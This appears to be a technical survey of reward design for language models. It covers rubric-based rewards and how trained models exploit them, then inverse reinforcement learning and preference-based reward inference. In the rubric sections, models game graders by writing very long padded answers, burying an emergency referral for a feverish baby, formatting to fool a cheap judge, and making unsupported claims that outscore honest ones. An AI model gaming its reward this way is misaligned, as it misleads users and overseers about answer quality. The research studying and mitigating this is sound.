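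During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric.

### Weighted sums, groups and gates

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. In the study, a language-model grader gave each model two scores on HealthBench. The coverage score uses criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind as the training reward. The appropriateness score uses the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria played no part in training.

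Training a small Qwen3 model on a weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made its answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. These results make the chest-pain example plausible.

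Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Science criteria often require a model to give a derivation, not just mention the right term.

To find the cause in medicine, the study changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
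| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. Putting the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. This is good evidence that summing the criteria causes some of the loss. Most of the loss remains unexplained, and the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame could still account for much of it.

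In an all-or-nothing scheme, an answer gets a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the chest-pain rubric puts the ambulance, the list of causes and the follow-up appointment in one group, with a combined weight of 1.6, and the other two criteria in a second group. The answer that omits the ambulance now scores 0.6/2.2, or 0.27, while an answer that completes only the first group scores 0.73. But the answer that consists only of "call an ambulance now" scores zero, because it completes neither group.

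Grouping can therefore still reward long answers. Rewards also add up across groups, so a model gains by completing more groups. This may be why the model trained with ProRubric, the study's own method, produced answers averaging 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer, for example, delays urgent care. These clauses partly compensate for rubrics that omit what an answer should avoid, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. ProRubric did no better on appropriateness than the single overall rating, and every repair in the table left the model well below its starting score.

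Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, with no reward, is simpler and did much better on this measure, raising appropriateness to 66.3. The model trained this way roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench but lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Where good sample answers exist, researchers still need to check whether a rubric reward improves on imitating them.

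A more direct fix for the chest-pain example is to give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. Yu and colleagues do this by labelling each criterion essential or additional. The answer that omits the ambulance then scores 0, and the curt one still scores 0.45. They trained a model with this reward on questions about images. Its average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training data, than that of a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

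Those comparisons changed several things at once, so they do not show how much the gate contributed. Someone also has to label the right criteria as essential. Once an answer has passed the gate, padding it with optional points still raises its reward.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) keep the sum and try to find better weights. In their example, an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting the pair in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) then gives the weights that best fit the comparisons.

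In the chest-pain example, suppose the model rates the ambulance as more important than each of the four optional points, and rates those four as equally important. The ambulance then gets $\alpha/(\alpha + 4)$ of the total weight. With $\alpha = 2$ this is one third, which is less than before. The ambulance outweighs the other four points together only if $\alpha$ is greater than 4.

On RubricBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, scoring with the learned weights identified the preferred answer 79.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for equal weights. Models trained with the learned weights also usually did better on tests of general conversation. Better weights can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and Yang and colleagues warn that a language model may not know enough medicine to judge which medical criteria matter most.

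### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

Models write many of the rubrics used in training, so it matters whether they notice what a careful expert would. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with 169 questions worded to call for a definite conclusion, although the accompanying evidence cannot settle them. An honest answer has to admit that the evidence is inconclusive.

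In each test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one. A checker then compares the attacker's answer with a list of claims that the evidence does and does not permit. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer makes a claim that the evidence does not permit and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

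One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. The model that wrote the rubric inferred no effect from the lack of trials, and awarded full marks on one criterion for the figure 0.0%. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence doesn't support any figure, scored 36.

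Across 150 of the questions, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and their scores fixed and changed only the checker, the failure rate moved from 33% to 76%. Nobody trained a model on these rubrics, so the results show that a dishonest answer can win, but not how often training would lead a model to give one.

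An obvious fix is to tell the rubric's writer to reward faithful use of the evidence. On the 45 hardest questions, this reduced failures from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, though only the reduction for Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on the same questions. A sound rubric is therefore possible, but its writer must already know that the question has no answer.

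### Making the judge harder to exploit

Other fixes keep the rubric's content the same and try to limit the damage from a weak judge. A model trained against the same criteria for long enough can learn a trick that works on any prompt, such as opening every answer with a bulleted list so that the judge marks it as well organised. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

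The researchers trained Qwen3 models with a cheap judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge rose to 72%. With dropout of half the criteria, the stronger judge's scores late in training averaged 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without dropout. In science, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%.

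Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. In medicine, stopping training at the peak without dropout would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train.

Finding the peak normally requires the expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answer without seeing the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow rubrics it hasn't been shown. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Because this signal tracks scores on the rubric, it cannot detect problems the rubric leaves out.

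Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which helped further in both subjects and at every model size. Both kinds of dropout only remove criteria, so they can't fill gaps in the rubric.

A judge may also contradict itself when it marks the same answer twice. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, have the judge mark every criterion five times on each of 16 answers. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance due to stable differences between answers and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance due to the judge's inconsistency, then the average of $K$ marks has variance

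$$\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}$$

The method keeps a criterion only if it is sufficiently likely that real differences between answers account for at least as much of the variation in marks as noise does. Developers can exempt criteria that they always want to keep. During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the signals from criteria were unstable. Compared with a weighted sum of the same repeated marks, filtering raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a larger model's from 69.7% to 74.3%.

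This filter cannot detect mistakes that a judge makes every time. Yin and colleagues found that removing the randomness from the judge's output made its marks more stable but lowered its agreement with human experts by more than 15%. Mahmoud and colleagues' three kinds of error recur across judges and throughout training, so many of these errors may well be stable enough to pass the filter.

The gains were also measured on new questions from the same benchmarks that supplied the training rubrics, which may be too easy a test. Yin and colleagues compared their filter with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ, and found that POW3R raised the small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 47.7%. In the dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues used different rubrics for training and testing, and a stronger judge for the test. POW3R scored 27.0% there,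 compared with 28.2% when the criteria's weights were left unchanged.

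## Inferring the reward from what experts do

Experts who write rewards or rubrics have to turn their priorities into numbers or criteria, and many of the errors described so far arise at that step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids it by having a program observe what experts do and look for a reward function that would explain their choices. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later.

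IRL is motivated by the fact that people often act well without being able to say how they weigh one thing against another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver balances speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. They note that people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, not by stating a reward function. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a cyclist is optimising. He finds IRL less obviously sensible in finance, where the costs and rewards are already real quantities.

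An agent could also copy the expert's actions without a reward, but it will soon hit something if it repeats the same movements, because the traffic is different on every drive. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give Russell's reasoning that a small change in the environment, such as more noise in how the car responds, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes what the driver wants. An agent that knows the penalty for a crash is 50 can evaluate a slower, safer route that no expert has taken, which it couldn't do with a copied rule about when to park.

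IRL's best-known early success was in helicopter flight. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of a flight, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

### What two choices reveal

Suppose an expert drives when the risk of a crash is 5% and leaves the car parked when it is 20%. Arrival is still worth 10, parking 0 and a crash $-C$. If the expert maximises expected return, then

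$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05\,C \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2\,C \le 0$$

The first inequality gives $C \le 190$ and the second gives $C \ge 40$, so we can infer only a range for the penalty for a crash from the expert's behaviour. The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour, under a given assumption about how the expert chooses.

The width of the range matters when the agent meets a new situation. At a 10% risk of a crash, driving is worth 4 if the crash penalty is 50 and -6 if it is 150. Both penalties fit everything the expert did, but the agent would drive if it used the first and park if it used the second.

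Seeing the expert's choice at a 10% crash risk would narrow the range to either 40 to 90 or 90 to 190. Choices are most informative when the expert is nearly indifferent, which is rare in everyday driving. Someone who drives every morning at a crash risk of one in a million shows only that the penalty for a crash is less than about 10 million. Unless that person sometimes refuses to drive, their choices set no lower limit on the penalty, which could even be zero.

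The calculation also assumes that the expert knows the risks and never makes a mistake. A later section covers what happens when this assumption is wrong, and the proofs about which ambiguities remain however much behaviour is observed. IRL algorithms differ mainly in how they choose a reward from the feasible set, or avoid having to choose.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. The long-run value of each state under the expert's policy is then

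$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The expert's action is optimal if, from every state, it leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the resulting condition. In terms of $V$, it must be true for every other action $a$ that

$$P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$$

where $\succeq$ means that each entry on the left is at least as large as the matching entry on the right. For the car, this condition produces the two inequalities above.

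A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because if nothing matters then every policy is optimal. To exclude this solution, Ng and Russell look for the reward that makes the expert's actions beat the next best ones by the widest margin:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \bigl(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\bigr)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. The last term penalises the total size of the rewards, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler reward that is zero in most states. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

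The car example shows the effect of these preferences. The expert's choice beats the alternative by $9.5 - 0.05C$ at 5% risk and by $0.2C - 8$ at 20%. The sum is $1.5 + 0.15C$, which grows with $C$, so without the penalty the program sets the cost of a crash at 190. If $\lambda$ is above 0.15, it sets the cost at 40. Linear programs typically have their solutions at the corners of the permitted region, but the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either end of the range to the middle. As The Gradient notes, Ng and Russell accepted that other rules for choosing a reward might be useful.

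The algorithm needs the expert's full policy, which nobody has for a human driver. To work from recorded drives instead, Ng and Russell describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as average speed. They find weights under which the expert does better than every policy tried so far, train a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeat.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng built on this alternation but dropped the aim of finding the right reward. They assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. A feature might record whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in. A policy's feature counts are the discounted totals it can expect:

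$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The expected return of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If its feature counts are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's counts $\mu_E$, and the weights have length at most 1, then

$$\lvert w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E \rvert \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

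This holds for any such weights, so the agent does nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward without anyone knowing what that reward is. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature counts from recorded drives, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below $\varepsilon$.
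4. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for those weights, calculate its feature counts and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, a person picks an acceptable policy from the collection, or the program mixes several by choosing one at random at the start of each drive. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

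In the car example, suppose half of all trips carry a 5% risk and half carry a 20% risk. The expert arrives on 47.5% of trips, crashes on 2.5% and parks on 50%. An agent that matches these three rates gets the same average reward per trip as the expert, $4.75 - 0.025C$, whether the crash penalty $C$ is 40 or 190. The remaining ambiguity about $C$ therefore does no harm on these trips.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid, where it needed far fewer demonstrations than policies that imitated the expert directly. They also built a driving simulator in which the car travels faster than all other traffic. One of them demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes, including a "nice" style that avoids collisions above all and a "nasty" one that hits as many cars as possible. In every case, the agent learned to drive in a similar style. A person had to judge the similarity,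 because there was no true reward to score the agent on.

Abbeel and Ng say that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, and the signs mostly do. For the nice driver, a collision has a weight of -0.0767, the right lane 0.0318 and the middle lane 0.0078. But the relative sizes are odd. Leaving aside features whose weights they did not publish, a tenth of a second in collision lowers the reward as much as about a third of a second in the middle lane instead of the right. A driver whose first priority was avoiding collisions would not accept that trade-off. The algorithm guarantees only the match in feature counts, so these weights may be a poor guide to what the driver wanted.

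This limitation weakens the argument from transfer. The guarantee applies in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the car then meets a 10% risk, it can't decide what to do by matching past arrivals and crashes, and has to rely on a reward that may be wrong.

Someone also has to choose the features. Suppose the only feature is distance from the left edge of the road, and the expert keeps to the centre. An agent that flips a coin before each drive, then hugs either the left edge or the right, has the same average distance as the expert. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is small if the features miss only a small part of the reward, but this feature would miss a large part for a driver who cares about staying on the road.

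### Allowing for mistakes

The coin-flipping driver is one of many that match the expert's feature count. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses among them by assuming as little as possible. It picks the most spread-out (highest-entropy) probability distribution over trajectories that has the right feature counts. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the corresponding reward as the "most non-committal" one consistent with the demonstrations. The feature count gives no reason to avoid the space between the two edges, so the method does not choose a driver who never uses it.

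If actions have certain outcomes, the chosen distribution has a simple form. With $f(\tau)$ for the feature counts of a trajectory $\tau$,

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\bigl(w \cdot f(\tau)\bigr)}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the top line over all possible trajectories. One extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but expensive ones are rare. The program looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable, and the gradient of the average log-probability is

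$$\nabla_w L = f_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f(\tau)\right]$$

This is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the model crashes more often than the expert, training lowers the weight on crashes until the two rates are equal. The all-zero reward is no longer a problem because $L$ has a single peak, so that reward is the answer only if the expert's feature counts match those of someone acting at random.

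When outcomes involve chance, the method needs a "causal" version in which each choice can depend only on what has already happened. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Applied to the car, it gives a single number. Let the expert drive with probability

$$P(\text{drive}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-V/\beta)}$$

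where $V$ is the expected return of driving and $\beta$ is how erratic the expert is. With $\beta = 1$, the crash cost that best explains driving once at 5% and parking once at 20% is about 76. With $\beta = 5$, it is about 103. The difference decides what the agent does at a 10% risk, because a cost of 76 makes driving worth 1.4 and a cost of 103 makes it worth -1.3. The expert's two choices are the same in both cases, so the decision rests on an assumption about how often experts slip.

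Bayesian IRL keeps the whole range instead of choosing one reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge about the reward with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The first factor on the right is again a model of how the expert chooses. The second is the prior, which measures how plausible each reward was before anyone watched the expert.

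This has a clear advantage when mistakes are serious, since the program can report that it is unsure and ask for another demonstration. The prior still has a large influence while data are scarce. If an expert never errs and every crash cost was equally plausible beforehand, then every cost from 40 to 190 remains equally plausible. The average is 115, so the agent should park at 10% risk. An equally reasonable prior treats all levels of acceptable risk as equally plausible. The expert's limit is then equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the average crash cost is about 82, and the agent should drive at the same 10% risk.

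### A discriminator as the reward

Maximum-entropy IRL requires computing how an agent would behave under each candidate reward. This is manageable on a small grid but not for a language model or a robot with cameras. Adversarial methods replace the hand-picked features with a neural network and improve the agent and the reward together. The best known are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) and adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018).

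The neural network is a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a piece of behaviour came from the expert and not the agent. In the version used by Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's reward is

$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D)$$

Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to separate the expert's behaviour from the agent's latest attempts and teaching the agent to earn more of this reward. Suppose a manoeuvre makes up 30% of the expert's driving but only 10% of the agent's. An ideal discriminator trained on equal amounts of data from each gives the manoeuvre $D = 0.75$ and a reward of about 1.1. Once the agent uses the manoeuvre as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

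An agent that matches the expert perfectly therefore leaves behind a reward of zero everywhere, with nothing to transfer. AIRL avoids this by giving the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D = \frac{\exp(r)}{\exp(r) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The agent's probability of taking the action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is now a separate term, so $r$ can stay informative when $D$ reaches 0.5. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *rePIRL* that training this kind of discriminator is equivalent to optimizing a maximum-entropy objective.

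Adversarial methods remove the need to choose features, but the network's design and training then resolve the ambiguity, and these are harder to inspect than a prior or a noise level. In the car example, a discriminator would learn to penalise driving at 20%, because only the agent does it. Its reward for driving at 10% would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

### Learning from answers that nobody can check

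For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and a demonstration is an expert's written answer. Many subjects have plenty of good answers but no program that can check a new one. Models usually learn from these answers through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the expert's text a high probability. This method copies the expert directly, so it has the weakness that Abbeel and Ng described. After an unfamiliar first step, the model has no demonstration to follow.

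Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, instead use an adversarial method called RARO. They start from an update that raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the model's own, just as the maximum-entropy gradient subtracts the model's feature counts from the expert's. In practice, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer, and the policy is rewarded when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get part of the reward for a tie.

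Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a large set of general mathematics problems. In the third task, the model writes a poem to a prompt, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than the expert's poem.

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5B model (% correct) | DeepMath, 7B model (% correct) | Poetry, 7B model (% of wins) |
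|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best of three other methods without a checker | 40.4 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not possible |

Of the three other methods, one has the model write its own explanations for expert answers, another trains it to prefer expert answers to its own, and the third rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. RARO outperforms them all. On DeepMath, plain copying did slightly worse than no training.

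The mathematical tasks are a weak test of learning without a checker, because the critic is always given the expert's answer during training. If that answer is correct, the critic can do well just by checking whether the two results agree. In one experiment, however, Cai and colleagues had the 1.5B model write 16 answers to each DeepMath question and ran a knockout tournament, with the critic choosing the winner of each pair. The critic had no expert answer to compare against, yet accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%, so it had evidently learned something about what makes a solution good.

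Poetry is closer to tasks with no agreed best answer. GPT-5 judged the poems but took no part in training, so the model, unlike those trained on rubrics, had no chance to learn its judge's particular weaknesses. But no human readers compared the poems, and the model still lost to the expert most of the time, with a win rate of 25%.

RARO also depends on details that have little to do with the theory. Without a store of old answers to keep the critic from forgetting, the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. People also cannot read the reward as they can a rubric. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable critic to future work, and other researchers recover rewards as program code, which a later section describes.

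### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A critic that scores only finished answers cannot show where the reasoning went wrong. Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, learns a reward that can score every token of a chain of reasoning.

The researchers found it unwise to label all expert text good and all model text bad, because a discriminator can separate the two by style. They therefore also label the model's solutions good if their final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions with errors the researchers inserted. This is a sensible fix, but it uses the expert's answers as an answer key. Although the method needs no separate checker, it would be hard to use for an essay or a treatment plan, where two good answers need not match.

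The researchers tested R-AIRL against supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, R-AIRL scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher. On MedReason, which tests clinical reasoning, it scored higher with two models and lower with the third, but each difference was under two points and within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a range of subjects, it scored higher with two of the three models.

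These figures use whichever version of the reward worked best for each model and task. The three versions score only the end of a solution, every fifteenth token, or every token. The choice mattered a lot. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B got 85.8% right when the reward scored only the end and 38.4% when it scored every token. With supervised fine-tuning, it got 70.1%.

Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward could rise during training with no lasting gain in accuracy, especially when it scored every token. They noticed this because they had held-out questions with known answers. A developer working on a task with no right answers would see only the rising reward and could easily pick the wrong version.

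The learned reward was better at ranking finished solutions. Given 16 attempts at each question, choosing the one with the highest reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that training had damaged most, but this raised its score to only 55.7%.

To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, the researchers changed a single number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the steepest drop in reward. With the best model, the drop came within one token of the change in 66% of cases, against about 12% by chance. Training had also included deliberately corrupted solutions, so mistakes that arise naturally may be harder to find.

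Wu and colleagues' rePIRL returns to maximum-entropy IRL. For a language model, the sum $Z$ would run over every possible text. They estimate it from texts that the current model writes, weighting each text by

$$\frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{\pi(\tau)}$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is the model's probability of writing it. This corrects for the fact that the current model isn't yet the best one for the current reward. The demonstrations came from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved each problem four times.

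The 4-billion-parameter model trained with rePIRL averaged 41.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and 39.8% on two coding benchmarks. The same model averaged 38.4% and 35.5% when trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Training it to copy Claude's solutions lowered its mathematics average from 30.5% to 25.7%.

These gains are useful, but they do not show that rePIRL works without a checker. In the main experiments, the reward for correct final answers had ten to twenty times the weight of the learned reward. The checker also sorted the model's attempts, so that only failures counted as examples to avoid. When Wu and colleagues dropped correctness from the policy's reward, a 3-billion-parameter model still improved by 13.6 points on one mathematics benchmark. That is better evidence that demonstrations can supply a reward, though correct demonstrations are easy to recognise in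 mathematics.

### Is supervised fine-tuning already a form of IRL?

Copying experts can be a form of reward inference, though the comparisons so far treat the two as rivals. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a special case of IRL, namely inverse soft Q-learning with no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward.

The proof uses two identities. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the value of the text so far. A maximum-entropy expert chooses tokens with log-probability $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since adding a token always leads to one known next text, $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the value of that next text. Putting these together gives

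$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't change the best policy. Summed over a whole answer, they cancel except at the start and end, and the IRL objective becomes the log-probability of the expert's text, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning maximises. In every fine-tuned model, the log-probability of each token is therefore a reward for that token.

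A model trained with log-probabilities as its reward learns to stop early, because they are never positive and each extra token can only lower the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted from each token's log-probability the value that the same model gave it halfway through fine-tuning. The difference is positive for tokens that the second half of training made more likely. The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as before.

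GPT-4o compared the new models' answers with the fine-tuned models' answers on three sets of instructions, where a 50% win rate would mean no difference. The new models won between 55.2% and 66.7% of comparisons on two sets and up to 66.8% on the third. Models trained on the plain log-probabilities, without the subtraction, won between 40.3% and 50.6%, so this training usually made them worse.

The improvement seems to come from the subtraction, which pushes the model further in the direction it moved during fine-tuning. The theorem alone does not explain it, because a model that maximises the plain log-probability reward together with entropy can at best reproduce the fine-tuned model it started from. The subtraction may be a good way to get more out of demonstrations, but that is not the same as discovering what the expert wanted.

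The equivalence also shows that a recovered reward may contain little information. The log-probabilities explain the expert's text perfectly, but they only describe which tokens the expert tends to choose. In the car example, we would learn from them that the expert drives at 5% and parks at 20%, but nothing more about how bad a crash would be.

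## Inferring the reward from comparisons

An expert's ordinary driving reveals little about how heavily to penalise a crash, because experts rarely have to choose between options they consider almost equally good. A program can create such choices by showing an expert two courses of behaviour and having the expert pick the better one. The expert doesn't need to perform the task well or assign a number to any outcome.

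*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) argues for inferring a robot's reward function from human comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes near-optimal demonstrations, but people often can't provide them, for instance because a robot arm has many joints or is awkward to control remotely. They may still be able to say which of two attempts went better.

### Turning answers into a reward

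The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $R$ is the return and $\beta$ is how erratic the person is, as in the previous section. Two behaviours with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of $2\beta$ raises the better one's chance to 88%. Training looks for the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable, by minimising the loss

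$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

In the car example, let arriving be worth 10, parking 0 and a crash $-C$, with $\beta = 10$. An expert compares a month of driving with a month in which the car stayed parked. The expert prefers eight arrivals and one crash to parking, but prefers parking to four arrivals and one crash. The loss is then

$$L(C) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{80 - C}{10}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{C - 40}{10}\right)$$

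The first answer lowers the estimate of $C$ and the second raises it. By symmetry, the loss is lowest halfway between 40 and 80, at $C = 60$, where it is 0.25. It rises to 0.36 at 50 or 70. If the expert also prefers parking to six arrivals and one crash, the best estimate rises to about 71. Without the first answer, the loss would keep falling as $C$ grew.

Each driving record covers several trips because comparing single outcomes may reveal only their order. An expert who never errs prefers arriving to parking and parking to crashing, whether the reward for a crash is −5 or −5 million. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a gamble that has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Winning beats abstaining and abstaining beats losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only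 at 11.

The model also assumes that only the two returns affect the answer. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives peer review as a counterexample. A reviewer may find a paper mediocre because they have just read an exceptional one, or become less tolerant of marginal papers as their workload grows. The model treats such effects as noise.

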